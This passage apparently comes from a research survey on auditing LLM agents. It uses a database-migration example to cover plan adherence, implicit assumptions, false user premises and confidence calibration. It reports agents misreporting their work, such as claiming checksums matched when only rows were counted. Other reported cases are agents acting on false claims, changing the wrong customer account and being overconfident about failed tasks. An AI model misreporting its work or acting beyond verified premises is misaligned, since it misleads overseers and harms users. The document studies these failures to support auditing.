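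Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined the written reasoning instead. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. They analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models that reveal their full reasoning, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and GPT-OSS. They excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models because these provide only summaries.

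GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The moves the player considered form the first level, the opponent's possible replies the second, and so on. On 140 traces, these trees closely matched ones a person had drawn up, with an average similarity of 0.956 out of 1.

The researchers then compared two ways of predicting the player's move from its tree. One worked back from the deepest positions, assuming that each side would choose its best reply. The other judged only the board immediately after each candidate move. The second method predicted better for all 13 models with enough data. A third method could give the deeper positions any weight, and the weight that predicted moves best was close to zero.

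Chen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning of three models affected their moves by removing passages and having the models choose again. Removing the discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, so the reasoning did influence the moves. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effects reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper lookahead, the part that looked most like planning, made almost no further difference. The study covered only one game, so it is unclear whether the same holds for tasks such as a migration. Auditors still have reason to be cautious about a planning trace that follows each alternative several steps ahead, because the agent may have chosen based on the first step alone.

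Choosing one step at a time can lead an agent to miss large rewards. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In each situation *s*, the agent scores every available action *a* by how promising it looks now, *u(s, a)*, and takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose action A scores slightly higher than action B, but everything after A is worth nothing and B leads to a reward of *M*. The greedy agent gets nothing, however large *M* is. Keeping several of the best-looking routes open does not solve the problem, because B may still score too low to be among them. In some such cases, looking one step further ahead is enough to find the best route.

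Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that require an agent to move through a network of linked facts that always contains a route to the answer. They ran their main diagnosis on Llama 3.1 8B and wider tests on Llama 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all now old models. The researchers set traps in which the most attractive action led to a poor position. At the first step, greedy agents fell into 55.6% of these traps, and after a first error they recovered only 5.4% of the time. Agents using FLARE, a method that simulates possible futures and replans after every action, fell into 17.8% of the traps and recovered 29.7% of the time. When the researchers forced the right first step, the methods they compared did about equally well.

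The mathematics applies to any agent that chooses greedily, but it does not prove that language models choose this way. In the main experiments, the researchers imposed the greedy rule on the agent. A model free to reason at length could compare consequences before choosing, although the four-in-a-row results suggest that it may make little use of them.

### What a departure from the plan can mean

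If a migration plan calls for checksums but the log shows only a row count, the agent may have made a mistake, adapted sensibly or never used the plan at all. The surrounding records can help an auditor tell which.

| Explanation | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent later reports that the checksums matched, or carries on as if it had computed them |
| Sensible adaptation | An earlier log entry supplies a good reason, such as a failed checksum command, and the agent chose a substitute that could still detect damaged data |
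| A plan that never guided the work | The agent departs from the plan early and often, never refers to it again, and acts much the same when it has no plan |

Adaptation is easier to recognise when an agent declares that it has revised its plan, but agents can also adapt without saying so, as GPT-5 mini did when it skipped reproduction on easy bugs. The auditor then has to judge whether the information available at the time justified the change. A row count would be a poor substitute for checksums even if the agent had declared the switch.

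High adherence can be misleading too. Devstral-small navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in most runs even with no plan in its instructions. When Liu and colleagues told it to patch before reproducing, it often kept to its usual order. Its high coverage and order scores under the standard plan are therefore weak evidence that the plan guided it.

The most direct test is to rerun the agent with the plan removed or altered and see whether its actions change. For the migration, the company would need to do this on a test copy of the old database. It would also need to run the agent several times with each plan, because Liu and colleagues found significant differences in which problems an agent solved even when the plan stayed the same.

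## Declaring assumptions

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still fail because the plan depends on a false assumption. The first migration plan depended on no customer changing a record during the copying, but the agent did not list this assumption. If the agent had listed it, the company could have corrected it before the agent ran the first command.

### Finding the assumptions in a piece of code

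Code is a convenient place to look for assumptions because it shows which choices the model made. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counts a claim as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. Some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would make the code behave differently on at least one input the prompt allows.

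The third condition excludes details such as variable names. One of Wu's examples is a request for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line answer returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stopped at the first pair, and returned an empty list if there was no such pair, though the request specified none of this. Wu also counts choosing a faster method that uses more memory as an assumption, but this meets the third condition only if running time counts as behaviour.

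The migration assumption passes the same test. The company's instructions do not mention customers changing records, the copying works properly only if they don't, and a script for a busy database would pause the website or track the changes. But unlike the choice to return an empty list, which a developer can simply approve, this assumption is a factual claim, so the auditor needs evidence.

AssumptionMiner, Wu's system, works in four stages:

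1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the prompt and the code. It lists every design decision the prompt does not require and gives a realistic alternative to each.
2. **Record.** The model puts each assumption into a fixed format, with a description, a reason, the alternatives, a severity and a confidence score. It also assigns one of six categories: input validation, data format, error handling, storage, performance or security.
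3. **Link.** A program searches the code for the parts that share words with the description and narrows them to the relevant lines.
4. **Regeneration.** If the developer corrects an assumption, the model rewrites only the linked lines. It sees five lines of code on either side.

Wu illustrates this with a login system that scrambles passwords with MD5, an obsolete method. The developer changes "MD5" to "bcrypt", a stronger method, and the model rewrites the scrambling function.

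The later stages are less reliable than that example suggests. On 109 assumptions that developers had checked, the program linked the assumption to the right lines 57% of the time, slightly less often than a plain keyword search. Using a language model to find the lines raised this to 64%. Regeneration changed less than half as much code as rewriting the whole function, but 17% of the revised programs no longer compiled, whereas all the fully rewritten ones compiled. Most failed because correcting one assumption broke code linked to another. In the login system, the lines that dealt with a wrong password depended on the old scrambling method.

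### Why the extraction score falls from 0.816 to 0.66

Wu tested the extraction stage on 180 short programming tasks with a reference list of 676 assumptions. The score combines precision (P), the share of the system's assumptions that match the reference list, with recall (R), the share of the reference list that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best result without GPT-4o came from combining two open models. It was 0.816 under a lenient rule and 0.662 under a strict one.

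The lenient rule requires only that the categories match. If the reference list has an error-handling assumption about empty lists and the model's output has one about negative numbers, that counts as a match. The strict rule also requires the two descriptions to refer to the same decision, which a program checks by comparing their meaning.

The lenient score is a very weak test because four of the six categories each appear in at least 75% of the tasks. Based on the frequencies Wu reports, a program that always named those four categories, without reading any code, would score about 0.82.

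The strict score is more informative. It means the system missed about a third of the reference assumptions, and about a third of the assumptions it listed had no match in the reference list. But the score only measures agreement with another model, because GPT-4o wrote that list. Developers checked only the entries for 30 of the tasks, and they judged whether the listed assumptions were valid, so their check doesn't show how many GPT-4o missed. Security assumptions, potentially the most serious, make up only five of the 676, and no model scored much above 0.5 on them even under the lenient rule.

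### How often models volunteer an assumption

AssumptionMiner prompts the model to state its assumptions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) measured how often models mention their assumptions unprompted. The study had 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models write programs that predict outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The data describe past reports, including whether the agency investigated and whether anyone reported the child again within six months. The workers need to know the risk if they do not investigate. But investigated families received services, which may have prevented further reports. A program trained on every case could therefore rate a child as low-risk because similar children had received help.

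One remedy is to train the program only on cases the agency did not investigate. Let X stand for a child's recorded features, T = 0 for no investigation, Y for the recorded outcome, and Y(0) for the outcome without an investigation. The remedy then relies on two equalities between averages:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The left-hand side is the risk the workers want to know, and the right-hand side is the risk estimated from the uninvestigated cases. The first equality holds only if, among children with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk. If workers investigated more often when a caller sounded frightened, and the data do not record the caller's tone, the uninvestigated children would be safer than others who look the same in the data, and the program would underestimate the risk. The method also needs some uninvestigated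 cases for every kind of child it will assess.

In one version of the prompt, Zhang and Coston told the models to use this method. They counted the responses that used it correctly and named at least one assumption behind it. The six models tested in August 2026 did so in 2.4% of responses (13 of 534), and five newer models tested in September did so in 21.1% (95 of 450). A response could qualify without naming every assumption or discussing whether any of them was likely to hold.

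The newer models varied widely, as these counts out of 30 responses show:

| Model | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An auditor who had seen only Opus 5.5's child-welfare work might expect it to declare its assumptions, but in healthcare it usually didn't.

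The models could often name an assumption the method required. Another prompt explained how past decisions could affect outcomes but left the choice of method to the model. About 72% of the newer models' responses that adjusted for those decisions named an assumption, compared with 47% of the earlier models'. Perhaps models justify a method when they choose it but not when the prompt prescribes it. If so, a company that gives an agent detailed instructions has particular reason to ask it to state its assumptions.

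Declaring a problem does not fix it. When the prompt gave no guidance on the effect of past decisions, the newer models acknowledged the problem in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses but still wrote code that did not account for it. Of those 86 responses, 63 included a warning that the predictions did not represent the risk if there were no investigation. This warning would help anyone who read it, but the program would still produce the wrong predictions.

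Models also overlook what a user expects but does not say, and they cannot declare an assumption they have not noticed. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated expectations. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This figure does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-pro.

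### When the user's premise is wrong

Suppose the company tells the agent that nobody uses the website on Sunday mornings. The claim is no longer an assumption in the sense used here, because it came with the task, but it may still be false. A record of only the agent's own assumptions would omit it, so the agent should also record which claims came from the user and whether it checked them.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out when an agent may act on such a claim. The agent must have evidence that the claim is true, have asked the user and received an answer that settles the matter, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Only the first two are possible for a permanent deletion.

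They tested this with requests such as deactivating an employee's account. In some runs, the user added that the employee had no projects, although the account record showed one. This false statement reduced how often 27 earlier agents deactivated the account, from 67% of runs to 28%, apparently by prompting them to check the record.

False claims about other records had the opposite effect. Agents had to cancel a named passenger's flight reservation, and the search showed one reservation but a count of two matches. When the user said there was only one, 18 earlier agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record they were about to change but trusted claims about records they could not see.

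The newest models Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on the false claim about the record in front of them. They also opened the second reservation whenever the search mentioned it. But when the search returned one reservation and no sign of another, each model cancelled it in at least 93% of runs. A model can't solve this problem by searching more carefully. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same results whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases.

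They then added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. When the search returned the added customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers prevented this by making the search tool require a street address before returning any account. When users knew their address, the earlier agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer. A comparable safeguard for the migration would be a tool that counts changes to the old database and reports them to the agent.

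Agents make similar mistakes in conversation. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists cases where an agent accepts a user's vague description of a device without running an available diagnostic check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents sometimes damage correct work when a user wrongly blames it for a later problem. They damaged work they had just finished more often than work backed by saved evidence, which is a reason to keep the checksums after the migration.

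### Premise governance

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes "premise governance" to stop unexamined premises from leading to costly decisions. It gives each premise its own status (draft, contested, committed or rejected), whereas TRACE stores premises in the record of the claim they support. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard set by the human expert. The system blocks an important action until every premise the action depends on is committed, unless the expert overrides the block and accepts the risk on record.

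In Jain's example, a physics teacher uses an AI assistant to set exercises on Newton's third law. The teacher wants the student to score at least 80% before moving on. The student scores 85%, but in class he cannot explain the law or apply it to swimming. The decision to move on was based on the assumption that a good exercise score shows understanding. Under Jain's scheme, the assistant would mark that assumption as contested and propose a short test in which the student explains the law and solves an unfamiliar problem.

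In the migration, the assumption "nobody writes during the copying" would begin as a draft. It could then be committed or rejected by counting changes on the old server, and the system would block the deletion until then. The scheme depends on the expert's standard of evidence, which can be wrong, as the teacher's 80% threshold was. Jain predicts that teams using the scheme would reach equally good decisions faster, but has not tested this.

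### Working out which conclusions fall

To block the right actions, such a system must track which premises each action depends on. AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979, Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the justifications for it. When a justification fails, the program withdraws any belief that has no other support. Doyle later stressed that such a program keeps beliefs in line with their recorded justifications but does not ensure that the beliefs are consistent with one another.

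Doyle's system kept one current set of beliefs, and finding the assumptions behind a belief meant tracing its justifications back step by step. The system in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it. A conclusion can have several such sets, and it keeps its support as long as every assumption in at least one of them holds. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains in its survey of the field that the system finds the smallest sufficient sets.

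Suppose the migration agent finishes copying at 11:00. It has compared checksums for the price list but not yet for the customer table. Its conclusions rest on four assumptions:

- **N:** nobody writes to the old database during the copying.
- **R:** the copy command reports every row it fails to copy exactly.
- **K:** matching checksums mean matching data.
- **S:** only the website uses the old server.

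The company then finds that a customer changed an address at 10:15, so N is false.

| Conclusion | Sufficient assumptions | Once N is false |
|---|---|---|
| The copy command reported no errors | None, because the log shows it | Stands |
| Every row the command read arrived intact | {R} | Stands |
| The new price list matched the old one at 11:00 | {N, R} or {K} | Stands because of {K} |
| The new customer table matched the old one at 11:00 | {N, R} | Falls |
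| After the switch, the company can delete the original without losing data | {N, R, S} | Falls |

The agent can keep the price list instead of starting again, but it must check the customer table and postpone the deletion. "Falls" means only that the conclusion has lost its support. The customer table might still match if the command had not yet reached that address at 10:15. De Kleer likewise distinguishes not believing something from believing that it is false.

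The labels also help when the agent has found a contradiction but not its cause. In the original run, the agent's only evidence was the mismatched checksums for the customer table. If N and R were both true, the checksums would have matched, so at least one of the assumptions is false. De Kleer calls such a set of incompatible assumptions a "nogood". He had used the same reasoning to find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works.

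In its second plan, the agent blamed customers, which amounts to rejecting N. A faulty copy command would explain the evidence so far equally well, and in that case R and the claim that every row arrived intact are both false. Copying only the changed records would then leave the damaged rows in place. The agent planned to repeat the checksums afterwards, which should catch the remaining damage, but an auditor could have questioned the diagnosis at 11:40.

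The method can require a lot of computation, because 20 assumptions can form more than a million different sets. For language models, recording the dependencies correctly is a bigger problem. In de Kleer's design, the program that made each inference also supplied its justification, but a language model writes ordinary text, so something has to extract the dependencies from it.

*Grounded Continuation* (2026) uses a language model to turn each remark in a conversation into entries in a dependency record. If a claim is later rejected, an ordinary program can withdraw everything that depended on it without calling the model again. *AutoResearch* (2026) keeps a similar record for the claims of an AI research system, but doesn't include nogoods, which are sets of assumptions known to be inconsistent. If the extraction misses a dependency, either system could keep a conclusion after a claim it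 depends on has been rejected.

### Which assumptions to list

No list of assumptions can be complete, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. The list above omits an important one. N covers only the copying, which ended at 11:00. If a customer changes an address at 11:20, before the website switches, deleting the original will lose that change even though N, R, K and S are all true. Adding an assumption about the time before the switch would still leave others unstated, such as that the agent has not confused the two servers. Wu leaves open whether any extraction method could guarantee finding every assumption.

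Lewis Carroll described a different limit in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He then asks why he must accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal. Achilles has him add a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on forever.

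The migration agent would face the same regress if it tried to list everything its reasoning used. It infers that the data match from "the checksums match" and K. It should list K because K could be false, for example if the checksum leaves out a column. But adding "if the checksums match and K is true, then the data match" wouldn't help, because however many premises the agent lists, it still has to apply a rule of inference to reach the conclusion. An auditor therefore has to check the steps as well as the assumptions.

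Even the assumptions an agent can list may be too many to read. Wu's reference list has about one for every three lines of code. At that rate, a 1,000-line migration script would have about 350, and a reader could easily miss the one about customers' changes among notes on data formats and error messages.

Jain replies that the expert should see only the premises on which the pending decision depends, with priority given to those that would change the decision if false. Each premise comes with the conflicting evidence, the consequences if it is false, and one or two ways to resolve it. For the switch at 11:00, the list would include N, because the agent should not switch the website if customers have changed records. It could leave out an assumption that the old server's clock is accurate.

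This is a good rule for what an auditor should read first, but the agent should still store the full list because a change of plan can make a minor assumption important. For example, the second plan copies the records that customers have changed since 09:00. If the agent finds those records by timestamp, an inaccurate clock could make it miss some.

Testing assumptions one at a time can also miss a serious risk. Suppose the company could restore lost records from either the original database or last night's backup. The switch could still go ahead if only one of them were damaged, so neither assumption would be listed, even though the switch would be reckless if both were damaged. De Kleer's labels would show that restoring records depends on at least one of the two being intact. Because the deletion removes the original, the assumption that the backup is intact should be listed first before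 that step.

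## Stating uncertainty step by step

A list of assumptions shows what an agent took for granted but not how confident it was in each item. If the migration agent lists "last night's backup is intact", the auditor needs to know whether the agent had good grounds or was guessing. The agent can attach a probability to each claim, but the auditor can use that number only after learning what it refers to, where it came from and how accurate similar estimates have been.

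### Facts, intentions and outcomes

An agent can be unsure about a fact, about what the user wants, or about what an action will do.

| Unsure about | Example from the migration | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Does the new customer table match the old one? | Comparing checksums |
| The user's intent | Does "the customer database" include closed accounts? | Asking the company |
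| The outcome of an action | Will the website work after the switch? | Rehearsing the switch on a test copy |

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that different doubts call for different responses. If the agent reports only that it is 70% confident in the migration, the auditor can't tell whether the agent should have run a check, asked a question or rehearsed the migration. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to clean a bar of soap but picks up a soap bottle. If its confidence in that choice is only 10%, it can ask the user before going on.

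### Four ways to obtain a number

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. This adds one line of output and works even when the developer keeps the model's internals private. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may reflect habit or the wording of the question. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round figures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though it still helped to rank tasks by likelihood of success.

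Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A program can average the probabilities of the chosen tokens, or calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Both measure uncertainty about wording, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can still score as uncertain if it splits that probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that, in long texts, neither measure separated true claims from false ones reliably better than guessing.

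A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning, which is hard to notice when the steps are fluent. *TrAC* (2026) illustrates this with an invented algebra problem. The model correctly derives x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but gives 8 as its answer. Each step is short and confident, so the token probabilities do little to reveal the error. *TrAC* has the model read the finished trace and answer again, and the error shows up because the second answer, 10, differs from the first.

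A third method is to run the model several times and measure how often the results agree. If the model reports in eight of ten runs that the tables match, the confidence is 0.8. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and it is hard to define for actions. Lin and colleagues note that different database queries may return the same result, and identical requests may return different results if the data changed in between. The migration agent could propose a deletion command ten times but run it only once.

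Probes read a model's hidden states and can find information that the answer leaves out. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models two named values separated by filler text and asked for the first. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong value, but a probe recovered the right one in 74% of those cases, compared with about 2% expected from guessing. A probe needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on an agent's actions during a long run.

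All four methods measure properties of the model, so none of them would detect that a customer changed an address at 10:15 unless some sign of the change had reached the model.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if 90% of the claims it makes with 0.9 confidence are true. Calibration describes many claims together, so one false claim at 0.9 does not show poor calibration. For the same reason, *Blind Spots* (2026) compares a model's predicted chance of completing a task with its success rate over repeated attempts.

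The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. It takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It requires no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

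Suppose the migration agent makes ten claims. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are true. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of those are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 for the claims at 0.9 and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 for the claims at 0.6. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.225.

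The table compares these figures with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same claims. It includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
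| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, after correction | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Giving every claim a confidence of 0.6 produces a perfect ECE, because six of the ten claims are true, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which claims to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. Correcting the figures to 0.8 and 0.4 removes the calibration error but doesn't change the ranking. An auditor therefore needs measures of both ranking and calibration.

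### How well calibrated models and agents are

On short questions, some models do about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences do not come from calibration alone. Developers have since released newer models.

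Agents on long tasks have done much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models fix software on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, both during the run from the work so far and afterwards from the finished patch.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate after the run |
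|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones, so a falling estimate was not a useful warning. Estimates made after the run were also poor at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

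Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, a one-line patch failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success because it looked plausible. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. Across all tasks, this instruction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, however, confidence fell equally on good and bad patches, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01. Estimates for Claude and Gemini fell more on bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

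The error can also change direction during a run. Lin and colleagues asked an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B to state its confidence in the current action and its forecast for the whole task at every step of 512 ALFWorld runs. On average, the task forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over steps 41 to 50. One reason is that successful runs tend to end early, so most of the runs still going at step 41 were failing, and the agent didn't allow for this in its forecasts. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken did better than the agent's on ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

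In the same runs, the agent's confidence in single actions was too low throughout, but it still averaged 0.86 at the first step that took the agent further from its goal. Only 10% of the runs with such a mistake succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B was also underconfident about its actions and overconfident about the whole task by the end, so one can infer little about calibration on one from calibration on the other.

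Training can improve these figures. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model expressed low confidence in most of its errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched the task's outcome. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but on ALFWorld it did not get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A company can use confidence of this kind to decide which jobs to give an agent, but an auditor reviewing one finished migration needs confidence that reflects how good that attempt was.

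### From single steps to the whole task

Suppose the migration agent gives its four steps confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, all well calibrated, and the migration succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the four confidences, 0.894.

Without independence, the four numbers give only a range. The chances of failure are 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.11. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the migration fails 11% of the time and succeeds 89% of the time. If the other steps fail only in runs where the second step also fails, the migration fails 5% of the time. The chance of success therefore lies between 0.89 and 0.95. For n steps, the limits, known as Fréchet bounds, are:

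max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

For four reliable steps, the range is narrow enough to be useful. For 100 steps at 0.99, the chances of failure add up to 1, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.99. Multiplying the confidences gives 37%, which is only one possibility in that range. An auditor can't work out how much to trust the whole run from its step confidences alone, even if they are all perfectly calibrated.

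Multiplying the stated probabilities gives the exact chance that every step succeeds if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, 0.97 for the third step would mean the chance that it succeeds given that the first two have. This works however the steps depend on one another. The agent's instructions should therefore specify whether to state this conditional probability or the unconditional one. The conditional probability is harder to check because only runs with no earlier error provide evidence about it.

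Lin and colleagues measured how inaccurate multiplication is in practice. In the Qwen runs on ALFWorld, they counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the actual success rates of single steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20, but 62% had none. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Errors tended to fall in the same runs, so more runs were free of them than multiplication predicted.

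When they multiplied stated confidences instead, overconfidence was the larger problem. In chains of four separate questions, ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. The two faults can have opposite effects on the product, so a product that happens to match the success rate on one set of tasks may not match it on another.

An early doubt can also drop out of the record. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an uncertain early decision becomes a premise for later steps. For example, the migration agent might be only 60% sure that the timestamp column records every change. If it then selects the changed records by timestamp and reports 99% confidence that the query ran correctly, that figure may be right, but a reader could easily take it as confidence that the query found every changed record. The dependency records used for assumptions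 would help by showing that the result also depends on the 60% claim.

### Uncertainty trace profiles

A program can also look for patterns in how uncertainty changes over a run, instead of multiplying confidences. *GRUET* (2026) compares several simple summaries of coding agents' uncertainty, such as the average over all turns, the first or last turns, and the highest values. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested several more elaborate formulas that weight each step's uncertainty. None beat the best simple summary, although that summary was chosen with hindsight.

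Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, describe the shape of the whole curve. At every token, they measure uncertainty in three ways:

- the entropy of the model's predictions
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5
- how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the model's parameters, which serves as an estimate of how well its training prepared it for the prediction.

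They calculate each measure once for the next token and once for the final answer, which gives six curves. They reduce each curve to five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how closely it follows that line. These 30 numbers are the uncertainty trace profile. A simple classifier learns from labelled traces which profiles tend to accompany correct answers.

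Grünefeld and colleagues tested five small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). The best AUROC was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In correct traces, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly than in incorrect ones. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.801, though that may be most of the trace for a school arithmetic problem.

The method was much less reliable on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. The same type of classifier scored only 0.519 for Qwen 2.5, close to guessing, and 0.799 for Llama 3.1. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and set of problems, so an auditor would need labelled traces from similar work and access to the model's internals. The profile predicts only whether the answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound.

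### How TRACER scores a conversation

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the idea that a few bad moments, such as a loop or a misread tool result, cause most failures in long conversations. An average over the whole conversation would hide them. TRACER gives each step the highest of four risk scores, after weighting the last three:

1. **Surprise:** how improbable the model found its own words, ignoring numbers and common words such as "the".
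2. **Repetition:** how closely the agent's message resembles one of its recent messages, in both meaning and wording.
3. **Tool mismatch:** how far the meaning of a tool's output is from the agent's request.
4. **User mismatch:** how far the meaning of the user's reply is from the agent's message.

The score for the conversation combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single highest risk:

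score = (1 − w) × average of the top k% + w × maximum

Suppose nine steps have a risk of 0.1 and one has a risk of 0.9. The plain average is 0.18. If k is 20 and w is 0.5, the two riskiest steps average 0.5, the maximum is 0.9, and the score is 0.7. A conversation with a risk of 0.18 at every step has the same average but scores only 0.18.

The researchers tested TRACER on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using three models from 2025. It predicted failure better than four other methods in all nine combinations of model and business, with AUROCs from 0.673 to 0.809. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shop, it flagged 97% of the failed conversations within the first fifth of each conversation. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which were probably common, because this combination had the lowest AUROC of the nine.

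TRACER's signals also suit conversation better than database work. A checksum command outputs a string of letters and digits, which has little in common with the meaning of the request even when nothing is wrong. The repetition score could be more useful in the migration, since it might catch an agent that keeps retrying a failed copy. An auditor could use TRACER to choose which parts of a long record to read first, but its score doesn't show whether a particular inference was sound.

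### Whether a detector reads the reasoning

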